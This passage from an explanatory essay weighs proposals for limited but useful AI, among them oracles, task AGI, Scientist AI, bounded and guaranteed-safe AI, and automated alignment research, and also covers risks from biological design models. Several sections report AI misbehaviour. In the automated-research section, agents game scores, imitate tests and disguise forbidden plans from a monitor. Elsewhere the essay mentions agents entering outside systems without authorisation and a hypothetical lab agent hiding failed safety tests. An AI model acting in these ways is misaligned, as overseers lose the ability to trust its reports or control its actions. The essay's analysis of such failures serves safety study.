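But people can also build neither, which leaves the chance at *b*. The table includes this option, a much safer oracle, and an invented example of a relevant limited AI that is 60% likely to be safe and, if safe, 50% likely to settle the dilemma.

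| Default chance (*b*) | Build neither | Acting AI | Oracle, 90% safe | Oracle, 99.9% safe | Relevant limited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 16.2% | 5.4% | 5.9% | 31.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 16.4% | 9.8% | 10.9% | 33% |
| 30% | 30% | 17.2% | 27.6% | 30.7% | 39% |
| 50% | 50% | 18% | 45.5% | 50.4% | 45% |

The 90% safe oracle is never the best choice. It beats building nothing only when *b* is below about 8%, and in that range the acting AI is better. A 1% chance of settling the dilemma isn't worth a 10% risk of catastrophe. At 99.9% safety, the oracle beats both the acting AI and building nothing when *b* is between about 16% and 91%, although it improves on building nothing by less than one percentage point.

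The invented limited AI shows why people want one. It beats the acting AI whatever the default chance *b* is, and it beats building nothing as long as *b* is below about 43%. Optimists have much less reason to build it, because they would be risking a future that would probably go well anyway.

The formula undervalues the oracle in two ways. It treats every unsafe system as a catastrophe, but an oracle with bad goals might sit in its box and do nothing. It also assumes that a system that settles nothing leaves *b* unchanged. If *b* is 30% and the 90% safe oracle raises it to 33% by speeding up useful research, building the oracle is slightly better than building nothing. Bob dismisses such help as one more contribution to a big pool, and he may be right about pure mathematics, but the help only has to raise *b* by about three percentage points.

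### General AI with bounded orders

A developer who wants something between the oracle and the acting AI could build a task AGI, which carries out only bounded orders. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* gives several reasons this might be safer than an autonomous AGI. A task AGI can ask its users what they meant, both before and during the task. Its builders may also be able to describe one job without describing everything people value. Explaining how to cure cancer without killing the patients is difficult, but probably easier than explaining what a good future would look like.

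According to Arbital, this only moves the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". But a task AGI could still be relevant, because it could stop later AI projects from destroying humanity even if it were only narrowly aligned and couldn't solve the whole dilemma, as Arbital puts it elsewhere.

A task is bounded only if the AI can finish it. Suppose an AI's score is the probability that a certain car is pink. One coat of paint might bring this to 99%, and a second coat, a security camera and an armed guard would each add a little more. The builders could instead give full marks for any probability above 95%, so the AI could stop after the first coat. But hiring the guard would also earn full marks, so the score gives the AI no reason to stop. Researchers therefore also need low impact and mild optimisation, where mild optimisation means that the AI doesn't try as hard as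 it can. According to *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), MIRI and related organisations had become more interested in sponsoring work on such problems by early 2016.

The main disadvantage of a task AGI is what Arbital calls moral hazard. Its users are tempted to misuse it with every order they give, whereas the makers of an autonomous AGI are tempted mainly during development, when they may not yet be especially powerful.

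An AI could count as this type simply because it follows bounded orders, with no further attempt to restrict its abilities, as an earlier version of the page on LessWrong explained. Builders who also want to restrict its abilities need to know which ones they can separate. Yudkowsky pointed out that a general AI doesn't have separate handmade modules for thinking about cars and planes, so nobody can make one strong and the other weak.

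### An AI that doesn't understand people

Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* describes one of the few candidates for a relevant limited AI. The candidate is a task AGI, which Bostrom calls a "genie", that is allowed to model minds only in simple ways its builders have approved. Arbital compares it to the behaviourist psychologists who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. Like a "mindblind" AI, it might be able to invent nanotechnology but not to manipulate its programmers. The restriction might also stop it from simulating people in enough detail to make the simulations conscious, and might make it harder for the AI to improve itself.

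The restriction on modelling people is hard to enforce because people affect almost everything. An AI planning a battery factory has to forecast the price of lithium, which depends on what car buyers and governments want. Its builders would need a reliable way to notice when it is modelling people indirectly.

One option is to have people approve each new subject before the AI studies it. A concern raised on Arbital is that the AI might try to open a new subject involving human minds every second. If each of those 86,400 daily requests took a minute to check, the lab would need 180 people working eight-hour shifts. A large laboratory could afford this, but a minute isn't long to decide whether a line of thought is harmless.

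Christiano commented that the idea wasn't worth thinking about until researchers had run out of more urgent problems. He thought people would accept such a large loss of efficiency only if the world, or a group that had taken it over, was very well coordinated. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its builders could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He thought such an AI would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble one way or another.

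His second objection is a good reason not to rely on this restriction alone. A planner that would manipulate its operators if it understood them might still poison them by accident while running a chemical plant. But builders often want protection against faults they don't know about, and an AI that can't predict its operators would have a harder time getting around them. The loss of efficiency is a more serious problem, because it could make the project too slow to matter.

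### Asking people or predicting them

Christiano also doubted that an AI becomes much safer by asking people for every short-term goal. In an exchange with Yudkowsky in late 2015, he proposed an alternative he called an act-based agent, which predicts what its users would tell it to do.

Christiano started from a task AGI that works safely when it consults its users. He then imagined changing it so that it usually predicts their answer and acts on the prediction, asking them only occasionally. If the predictions are accurate, the new AI shouldn't cause a catastrophe unless the original would have caused one too. Actually asking users therefore adds protection only against bad predictions. Christiano expected most of these to be harmless, because even an AI with a poor understanding of people could predict that they wouldn't order their own deaths.

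An AI that asks people for decisions could require an enormous number of consultations. To make a long-term decision, people may need help from other AIs, which also need orders from people. Suppose each decision requires three consultations, each of these requires three more, and so on for five levels. A single decision then takes 363 consultations. Christiano thought this would put a system that might otherwise be good enough at an incredible disadvantage.

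Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted the thought experiment but doubted that the AIs people ought to build could predict their users reliably at the most critical moments. He imagined ten barrels of balls that people can see into but the AI can't. The people have said "red" for each of the first nine, so the AI reasonably predicts that they will say "red" again. But they can see that the tenth contains white balls, so to them the prediction is obviously wrong. Human values might surprise an AI in a similar way in situations nobody has met before, which is when asking would be most useful.

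Small omissions could also add up. Suppose the users have a 1% chance of making some crucial remark in each round of orders. An AI that always predicts their most likely response will leave the remark out every time, but real users would have about a 63% chance of making it at least once in 100 rounds. The AI could avoid this particular mistake by choosing responses at random in proportion to their probability, but only if it knew the remark was possible.

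Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could make a burrito without being able to predict what people would think of the long-term effects of AI-made burritos. It would try to change little else and would tell its users about any large effects it expected. He thought it more likely than not that a fully autonomous AGI would be much harder to build. Christiano preferred to have AI learn such caution, for example by having people reject plans with huge side effects until the AI learned to avoid them. In a related thread on Arbital, he argued that how well this would work is an empirical question. Yudkowsky's main worry was that people might not be able to answer that question before the first system on which everything depended.

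Developers have since mostly followed the learning route. They train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, and customers pay for agents that don't keep stopping to ask. This supports Christiano's point about cost. The evidence on safety is less encouraging because some of these agents have entered outside systems without authorisation.

### Machine-proved mathematics

Alice's hope that an AI could greatly advance mathematics can now be checked against real results. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions found by an early version of its Astra model, using about $2,000 worth of computation at the company's prices. Quartz (2026) reported that each problem had been open for at least ten years. The model also wrote complete proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

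On 6 October, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* introduced a much larger collection of 722 manuscripts in 372 groups, produced by an unreleased model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* reported that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and that nearly all the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt.

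One manuscript concerns Alice's example, the Riemann hypothesis. This is the conjecture that all the important points where a function called the zeta function equals zero lie on the line where the real part is exactly 1/2. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports a claimed proof by the model that none of these points has a real part greater than 7/8. This result is weaker than the hypothesis but would still be a major advance. Mathematicians had not confirmed it.

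OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that it revised 14 more. These 17 are about 2% of the manuscripts, but the share with errors could be much higher, since experts need time to read hundreds of papers.

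The papers can also be hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician described a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. With Lean, people can learn that a theorem is true without following the proof or trusting the AI that wrote it, which is the purpose of Alice's checker. But only about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the papers to be correct or fixable but worried about the ones without Lean proofs.

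Even a perfect proof checker confirms only the statement it is given. It would accept a proof that every even prime number greater than 2 is a perfect square, because no such primes exist. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means and is worth proving.

So far, events are consistent with Bob's view of the larger dilemma. A machine may have solved hundreds of open problems, but the results add to mathematics in general and are not part of a plan to end the danger from AI. Only a few weeks have passed, so one of the results could still matter for alignment. Bob also assumed that the machine couldn't think up theorems when he estimated that MIRI would gain only a week or a month.

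That assumption may no longer hold. Infobae reported that several mathematicians suspected the model had posed some of the questions itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed. If so, the model is closer to the version of the oracle that Bob rejected, because people are reading long arguments by a powerful AI on subjects it chose. The success of these papers is no evidence that Alice's sealed oracle would be safe, since OpenAI built something much less restricted.

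### Protein design

Protein design is a harder case for Yudkowsky's view because his example of a relevant powerful agent begins with it. ProteinMPNN, a narrow program that researchers at the University of Washington released in 2022, proposes protein sequences for that first step. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold can then predict whether those sequences will fold into the right shape, and a laboratory can make the protein to check. Neither program has a model of its operators or its own off-switch.

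These programs could learn from well over a hundred thousand protein structures that biologists had spent decades working out. Nobody has a similar collection of self-replicating nanomachines, so an AI that designed them would have to work much more from basic physics and chemistry, or plan experiments and learn from the results. The success with proteins shows that an impressive scientific task can be narrow, but it is weaker evidence about the later steps in Yudkowsky's example.

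One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum was more hopeful about those steps, arguing that an AI could design nanosystems knowing little except physics and chemistry, so it wouldn't necessarily be an agent or dangerous. People could check the designs in simulations and isolated environments, the commenter argued, even if they could never have invented them. Such checks work well for an enzyme, because a laboratory can measure whether it does its job. Relying on them is riskier for a machine that copies itself, because people also need to know what it will do outside the laboratory, and a single escaped copy might cause a disaster.

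Without nanotechnology, a protein model has no obvious way to settle the larger dilemma, since a new vaccine doesn't stop anyone from building a dangerous AI. The model might be more useful for helping biologists enhance human intelligence, which Yudkowsky counts as a pivotal act if it goes far enough. It would then be one tool among many in a long research programme. If the treatment worked only on embryos, the first people to benefit would need about twenty years to grow up, and somebody would have to hold back dangerous AI in the meantime.

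## Recent proposals for limited but useful AI

Since 2024, researchers and companies have proposed several kinds of AI that would do far more than certify theorems or design proteins, while lacking some property that makes capable agents dangerous. The question for each is whether it is much safer than an ordinary agent and still relevant.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed proposal is in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), which argues that an AI can be a dangerous agent only if it has intelligence, ways to act on the world, and goals. The proposed system, Scientist AI, would have as much intelligence as possible but no goals, and it could act only by stating probabilities. Its world model would propose theories to explain the data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

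The inference machine averages the predictions of competing theories, weighting each by how likely the theory is to be right. Suppose one theory, 70% likely to be right, implies a 10% chance that a new drug damages the liver, and a rival theory, 30% likely, implies a 60% chance. The machine should output 25%, whereas a scientist who trusted only the likelier theory would say 10%. Bengio and colleagues wanted this caution because a confident mistake could lead people to approve something disastrous.

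Scientist AI is being developed by LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson et al., 2026) bases the design on the idea that an AI can understand the world to any depth without having a preference about how events unfold.

Human writing is full of preferences, so the system needs a way to learn from it without copying those preferences. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that the builders would record most writing as evidence that somebody made a statement, and the AI would separately estimate whether the statement is true. For example, suppose the AI estimates a 90% chance that a dam is safe, and that the owner would call it safe 99% of the time if it were and 80% of the time if it weren't. The owner's assurance should then raise the estimate only to about 92%.

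Even an accurate predictor might gain by influencing what it predicts. LawZero's example is a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then loses on purpose. To remove this incentive, LawZero would train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never reward it for anything that happens after it answers. LawZero calls this requirement consequence-invariance. The predictor could still forecast the effects of its answers if someone asked.

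Some forecasts make themselves true, so an accurate predictor could still steer events. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) described a point that moves left or right along a line. If the predictor announces a chance between 25% and 75% that the point will move right, that becomes the actual chance. The predictor could steer the point towards 10 by announcing 75% whenever the point was below 10 and 25% whenever it was above, and all its forecasts would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues therefore required the predictor to treat left and right as mirror images. If it pushes the point right at 5, it has to push it left at −5, so it can't steer towards 10 from both places. They acknowledged that it could still steer towards 0.

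In the 2026 design, an "Explainer" chooses what to think about by suggesting statements that might help, such as the outline of a proof. The predictor then estimates how likely each statement is to be true. Separate code that people can inspect handles any searching or tool use.

### The guardrail and the proof

Before releasing an answer, the system would estimate whether doing so could cause harm. In LawZero's example, someone asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the system withholds the prediction. The same check could block risky actions by another company's AI agent.

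Small risks could still add up. If the guardrail releases any answer that raises the odds of a disaster by less than 1%, a thousand answers just under the limit could turn odds of one in a million into about one in fifty. Bengio and colleagues recognised that acceptable answers might combine in this way, and suggested giving the system a budget for its total risk.

Their main mathematical result limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

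chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

They group possible predictors by how far their answers are from the ideal ones. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the most that training can multiply this share by. If *R* is one in a billion and *C* is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor after training is at most one in a million.

The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that *R* and *C* are small is hard. Bengio and colleagues argued that *C* should be small because training never rewards harm, and that *R* should be small because a disaster would take many wrong safety judgments that fit together. In their example, a predictor checks a mental-health chatbot, and the harm occurs only if the predictor makes 100 mistakes about each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10^(−20,000).

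They gave this figure only to convey the scale, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But one gap in a predictor's knowledge can cause many mistakes. A predictor that never learned how flattery can slowly harm people might misjudge all 10,000 messages for that single reason, and the chance of such a gap could easily be 1%. The safety argument doesn't cover honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, so it is unclear how much it protects against such a gap.

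Nobody can calculate *R* or *C* for a real system. Testers could show that *R* is too large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any wouldn't prove that it is small. The 2026 paper also specifies what sorting human writing must achieve but gives no algorithm for it, and leaves experimental tests of the main assumptions to future work.

### From predictor to agent

Bengio and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that a user could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do next and then doing it. LawZero itself now hopes to build agents from the predictor. According to the interviewer Rob Wiblin, Bengio believes this is possible without losing the safety guarantees. But the published proof covers only the predictor, and LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agents as a subject of current research.

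Searching for good plans would require a much more accurate predictor than answering ordinary questions would. Suppose a program asks the predictor to score a million useless plans, and it mistakenly gives ten of them a 99% chance of success. A person who asks about one plan will almost never encounter such a mistake, but a program that picks the highest score will choose one every time. The same thing could happen with safety scores, even if the predictor is perfectly honest. This supports Yudkowsky's view that the danger comes from the search for plans that work.

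*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* predicts that the system would have the same kinds of alignment failures as agents. It also questions the idea of an AI that can predict the world but can't model itself. The 2026 version of the proposal avoids part of this objection because its predictor forecasts the effects of its own answers. But this forecasting gives it some of the strategic awareness that the off-switch argument requires, so its safety depends more on its having no goals.

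If the design works, a Scientist AI would probably be much safer than an ordinary agent, but it is less clear that it would change the overall outcome. Bengio and colleagues wanted the guardrail to be at least as capable as the agent it checks, so LawZero would have to keep up with the richest AI companies or persuade them to adopt its methods. Bengio argues that the design need not cost more and that developers could build it in stages, while his critics fear that it will arrive too late. A guardrail also protects people only from agents whose owners use it. Using the predictor to work out how to build a safe superintelligence would address the larger dilemma more directly, if the predictor were ready before somebody built an unsafe superintelligence.

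### Bounded AI

*Bounded AI might be viable* describes systems that can be agents but are restricted in where they can act and what they can do. The builders of such a system would have to specify how large its effects could be inside and outside its domain, and how easily people could interrupt it in each.

| System | Abilities it needs | Abilities it must lack |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assistant | Reading research papers, designing and running drug tests | Persuading people, copying itself to other computers |
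| Programmer | Writing and testing software | Planting security holes, improving itself, escaping |
| Robot surgeon | Planning an operation and explaining it to a doctor | Understanding its simulator well enough to break it |

The laboratory assistant is the most convincing of these, because drug chemistry has little to do with persuasion. The programmer is much harder to limit, because someone who knows how to find an accidental security hole knows most of what they need to plant one. An AI capable enough to be useful but not capable enough to be dangerous might therefore be possible for some jobs and not for others.

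Most of the essay's evidence for the zone came from the uneven abilities of AI models in early 2025. OpenAI's o1 could answer PhD-level science questions but couldn't play perfect noughts and crosses, even after someone taught it how. Dyslexia and dyscalculia show that an intelligent person can have one weak ability, although people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. The essay also pointed out that language models had not yet had much effect on the economy.

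This evidence is weaker now that models have become much more capable. It was never very strong, because o1's weakness at noughts and crosses was an accident, and builders of a bounded system need a weakness that lasts while they improve the system's other abilities.

To show that the zone exists, somebody could build a system that does an important job and invite experts to try to bring out its forbidden abilities. The experts should be free to add tools and further training, since connecting a model to other software can make it more capable. The zone would look real if the experts kept failing as the system got better at its job, but probably not if the forbidden abilities returned with every improvement.

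The essay describes a hoped-for indirect effect, which is that companies and governments might lose interest in racing to build AGI if bounded systems delivered many of the benefits of superintelligence. One commenter thought this was unrealistic because many developers would soon be able to build a dangerous AI and one of them would do it. The commenter wanted bounded systems to aim at a pivotal act instead, which requires more power and narrows the zone.

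### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft has announced a commercial version of a similar idea. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025), the head of its AI division, proposed highly capable systems that work on particular problems with limited autonomy. He expected several systems for separate domains to be easier to control than one that can do everything.

Suleyman's main example is medical diagnosis. He reported that a Microsoft system solved 85% of the difficult challenge cases published by the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while human doctors solved about 20% at most and needed more expensive tests. These are Microsoft's own figures, and the cases are not very representative of ordinary clinical work. Suleyman also hoped that AI would help provide cheap and plentiful renewable energy before 2040.

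A diagnostic system that can't do much else is probably safer than a general agent. But Suleyman also wanted to give everyone an AI companion that helps them learn, get things done and feel supported. Such a companion would work across many domains and would need to understand people very well, an ability that a behaviourist genie is designed to lack. He described what the systems would be for in much more detail than how Microsoft would keep them within their limits.

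Better medicine and cheaper energy, like curing cancer, aren't relevant in Yudkowsky's sense. A medical AI might become relevant if it helped enhance human intelligence, but Suleyman didn't propose this. Cheap electricity could even make matters worse by lowering the cost of running the data centres that train dangerous systems.

Suleyman recognised that less safe kinds of superintelligence might develop faster and operate more freely, and he called for companies and governments to work together. Without that cooperation, Microsoft's systems would do no more to prevent a dangerous AI than the voice assistants in Yudkowsky's deck-of-cards argument.

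Microsoft's motives may be mixed. Its agreement with OpenAI had previously barred it from doing its own AGI research and capped the size of the models it could train, as Fortune (2025) reported. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) interpreted the new project as an attempt to catch up in the AGI race, although Suleyman says he rejects the idea of a race. He may be sincere, but the real test will be whether Microsoft keeps a limit that drives customers away.

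### Guaranteed Safe AI

In 2024, researchers proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, an approach in which developers would prove that an AI is safe. The abstract of their paper, quoted in *Bounded AI might be viable*, lists three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the model.

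In the robot surgeon example, the world model would be a digital copy of the patient's body. The specification might be that the robot must not damage an organ without the operator's approval. The verifier would check a proof that the planned movements obey this rule in the digital copy.

The proof could be perfect and the patient could still come to harm. The patient might have an artery in an unusual place that the model doesn't show, or the robot might cut a nerve because the rule mentions only organs. Let *ε* be the risk that the proof allows if the model and the specification are right, and *δ* the chance that either is wrong in a way that matters. The total risk is then at most

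*ε* + *δ*

If *ε* is one in a million and *δ* is 1%, the guarantee gives a bound of about 1%, and making the proof a thousand times stronger would leave that bound almost unchanged.

The builders can partly protect themselves by requiring the proof to hold for several models. If the risk of serious harm is 0.1%, 0.5% and 4% under three plausible models, the builders can promise only that it is no higher than 4%. More models make the promise more trustworthy but often weaker, and with enough pessimistic models the robot would never be allowed to operate.

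A more ambitious version, the Open Agency Architecture, would apply this method to the whole world. Its designer, the researcher davidad, wants AI systems just short of AGI to help build a detailed simulation of the world. A more powerful AI would propose plans, and people would carry out only those that avoided catastrophe and met some rough human preferences in the simulation. Such a system could be relevant because people could use it to check a plan for ending the danger from AI.

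The specification would then have to cover everything important that a plan might damage. Bengio and colleagues face a similar problem when they define harm for their guardrail. They wrote that a definition that could withstand optimisation pressure would arguably already solve the alignment problem, but that theirs needn't be perfect because only the guardrail and the safety analysis use it. Errors in the Open Agency Architecture's specification would matter more, because a powerful AI would be searching for plans that pass the test.

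The AI systems that build the simulation could also put mistakes in it, by accident or on purpose. They would have to write it in a language that a computer can check, but checking it for contradictions won't reveal a wrong figure for how fast a virus spreads.

Guarantees are therefore most believable for machines that work in small, well-understood settings, but those machines are unlikely to change the outcome. Guarantees for machines that could change it need a model and a specification that nobody knows how to write.

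### AI that does alignment research

An AI that helped align its successors would work on the larger dilemma directly, though Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether to expect such help. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested how well AI agents could do part of this work.

The researchers chose ten known failures, including deception, agreeing with users' mistakes, and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). For each failure, four agents first surveyed the research literature. Then five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and used the method to train a small model for about 30 minutes.

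The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60% to 80% achieves half of the possible improvement, a result of 50%. Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five tests with a geometric mean, so that neglecting one test would sharply lower the combined score. Three results of 50% give a combined score of 50%, while results of 80%, 80% and 0% give a score of 0. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

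For all ten failures, the top method improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In nearly all cases, they reduced the bad behaviour when an automated auditor questioned the models over several turns.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 experienced researchers, who each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The researchers worked on seven of the failures, and the agents beat the researchers' best idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while each researcher earned $150 an hour.

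But the researchers had to submit their ideas without trying them out, and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. If 150 methods all achieve 30% of the possible improvement and the measurement is typically off by 5 percentage points, the luckiest will appear to achieve about 43%. Chen and colleagues acknowledged this bias and didn't treat the comparison as a direct contest. The results on unseen tests still suggest that the agents' methods had real effects.

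In a more realistic experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 produced roughly 2,400 training examples that raised the early version's score on an alignment audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the early version had already received some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 targeted.

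### Is an automated researcher still limited?

Opus 4.8 is a general model that can search the web, write programs and train other models, so these agents lost very little ability. Their limits came from the task and the environment they worked in. They couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a monitor had to approve their code before they could run it. This makes them more like a task AGI than a system with restricted abilities.

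Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent reran an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In others, agents built training data that imitated the tests or disguised a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the cheating attempts became a method that Chen and colleagues reported, but they noted that the agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. The monitor also ran on Opus 4.8, so it might share the agents' blind spots.

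A more serious difficulty is that many alignment problems have no reliable test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AIs doing alignment research might produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if none of them is attempting sabotage. People would then wrongly believe that the next AI was aligned. If each generation of AI aligns the next, and each handover has an independent 5% chance of such an error, the chance of at least one error over ten handovers is about 40%.

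*Bounded AI might be viable* excludes alignment research as a whole from its safe zone because people understand the subject too poorly, but it allows AI to do parts that people can check. Chen and colleagues' experiments are good examples. They warned that the rest may go more slowly than capability research, because some failures might appear only after an agent has worked for days. According to Wiblin, Bengio considers it absurd to race to have untrustworthy models design their successors.

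Automated alignment research is probably the most relevant of the five proposals, since a small field needs even modest results and can use them directly. It is also the least limited. Fixing measurable failures might even be harmful if it made a model look trustworthy while leaving a worse fault in place.

| Proposal | What the AI gives up | Intended decisive use | Main unresolved doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
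| Scientist AI | Goals, and every action except stating probabilities | Blocking dangerous agents and helping to design safe superintelligence | Whether it stays safe inside an agent and arrives in time |
| Bounded AI | Abilities that would make it dangerous | Providing enough benefits to end the race to AGI | Whether the useful abilities can exist without the dangerous ones |
| Humanist superintelligence | Some breadth and autonomy | None for the larger dilemma; it aims at medicine, energy and companionship | What would keep the systems within their limits and stop less careful rivals |
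| Guaranteed Safe AI | Freedom to act without a proof of safety | Checking plans that affect the whole world, in the ambitious version | Whether anyone can write an adequate world model and specification |
| Automated alignment research | Little ability, but some freedom in how it works | Aligning more powerful successors | Whether people would notice errors that no test measures |

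## Dangerous narrow systems and where rules draw the line

The proposals for limited AI remove a capable system's goals, some of its abilities or part of its freedom to act. A biological design model has little of this to remove. It may propose a protein or continue a stretch of DNA, but it has no representation of its operators or an off-switch. If such a model could help somebody start a pandemic, people could solve the problem of dangerous agents and still suffer a catastrophe caused with AI. A law written for general AI might not cover the model.

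### What biological design models can do

Developers train these models on DNA or protein data, much as they train language models on text. Biologists use them to look for vaccines, drugs and useful enzymes, but the same knowledge could help someone make a toxin or a germ more harmful.

In March 2025, the US National Academies concluded in *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* that the AI tools of the time could design fairly simple things, including toxins, but couldn't design a new virus from scratch because there was too little suitable data to train a model to do it. Making and testing whatever a model designed would also take skill and a laboratory.

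The conclusion about viruses soon needed a qualification. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. These viruses can't infect people and are much simpler than the ones that cause pandemics. The researchers were also experts, so their result is weak evidence of what an amateur could do.

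In 2025, RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading biological AI tools and put 13 of them in their highest category of concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download and alter them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguards. Many of those 375 tools are probably harmless and don't need safeguards, so the eight open tools in the highest category are a better reason for concern than the 3% figure.

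Evo 2 is a DNA model from the Arc Institute. As a safeguard, its developers left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of its training data. This may work for a while, but people who download an open model can train it further on any data they like. Yudkowsky warns that a general AI can sometimes work out a missing ability from the ones it has. This may also be true of a model that has learned a great deal about DNA.

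### Misuse, accident and misalignment

Biological AI could contribute to a disaster in several ways, which call for different remedies.

| Type of failure | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A person wants to do harm and the system helps | A terrorist uses a design model to make a germ more dangerous | Controlling who can use the model and who can buy DNA |
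| Accident | Nobody wants the harm, but the system or its users make a mistake | A model wrongly predicts that a virus modified for gene therapy is safe | Testing and containment |
| Misalignment | The system pursues something its users didn't intend | An agent that runs a laboratory hides failed safety tests to finish its project | Alignment |

An accident can be hard to tell from misalignment, since both produce a result that nobody asked for. Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is one way to separate them. If the laboratory agent would report the failed tests once hiding them no longer helped its project, it was hiding them for a purpose. The gene therapy model would make the same wrong prediction whatever people did with it, so by this test its error is an accident.

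Yudkowsky's wide sense of "relevant" covers every row of the table, but the term "powerful agent" is mainly about misalignment, so a biological design model could be relevant without being a relevant powerful agent.

The types of failure can also occur together. A misaligned agent that wanted to harm people might use a biological design model, just as a terrorist might. Safeguards against misuse would then protect people from the agent too, provided it couldn't get around them.

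### Do narrow systems get too little attention?

People who care about AI catastrophe have limited money and time. A funder that supports only work on relevant powerful agents will turn down a project to check DNA orders for dangerous sequences, however many lives it might save. The large AI companies have staff who study the risks of their own general models, while many biological tools come from university groups with no such staff. An objector can therefore say that the distinction leads people to neglect the risks of biological tools even more than they already do.

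The usual reply is that narrow systems need safeguards but not alignment theory. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, holds a similar view in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that AI tools will be disruptive, but that people can govern their risks like those of other powerful technologies. He lists AlphaFold as narrow AI.

Suppose 100,000 people use a design tool, ten of them want to cause a disaster, and each of the ten has a 1% chance of succeeding. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 10%. If the companies that sell DNA check their orders and stop nine attempts out of ten, the chance falls to about 1%. This doesn't require a theory of the tool's goals, because the tool has none. The attackers will look for ways around the checks, but the tool won't do so on its own. DNA sellers have already had to update their screening software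 to keep up with AI-designed proteins.

So the reply is right about alignment theory, but it doesn't settle how to divide the money. That depends on how likely an AI-assisted pandemic is, how bad it would be, and how soon a superintelligence might arrive. In Yudkowsky's deck of cards, preventing a pandemic removes a card that could end the game early but leaves the aces in place. Someone who expects a superintelligence within a few years will probably spend most of their money on alignment, while someone who expects decades of gradual progress has more reason to worry about pandemics.

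The reply also gets weaker when a general agent can operate the narrow tool. A protein design model is hard for a beginner to use, which is some protection, but a language-model agent could choose the right model, run it and explain the results, so the beginner no longer needs the expertise. Neither system has to be able to both design proteins and understand the user, so a regulator that tests them separately may find neither very dangerous.

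### "Significant generality" in the EU

Companies need to know whether a law applies to them, so rule-makers have to use criteria that companies can check, rather than a term like "relevant powerful agent". The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), it regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and the general-purpose models inside them by their capabilities.

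A narrow system can count as high-risk because of what people use it for. Under draft guidance described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a program that ranks job applicants is high-risk if its scores are the main basis for a decision, but one that finds discriminatory wording in job adverts isn't. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as toys and medical devices.

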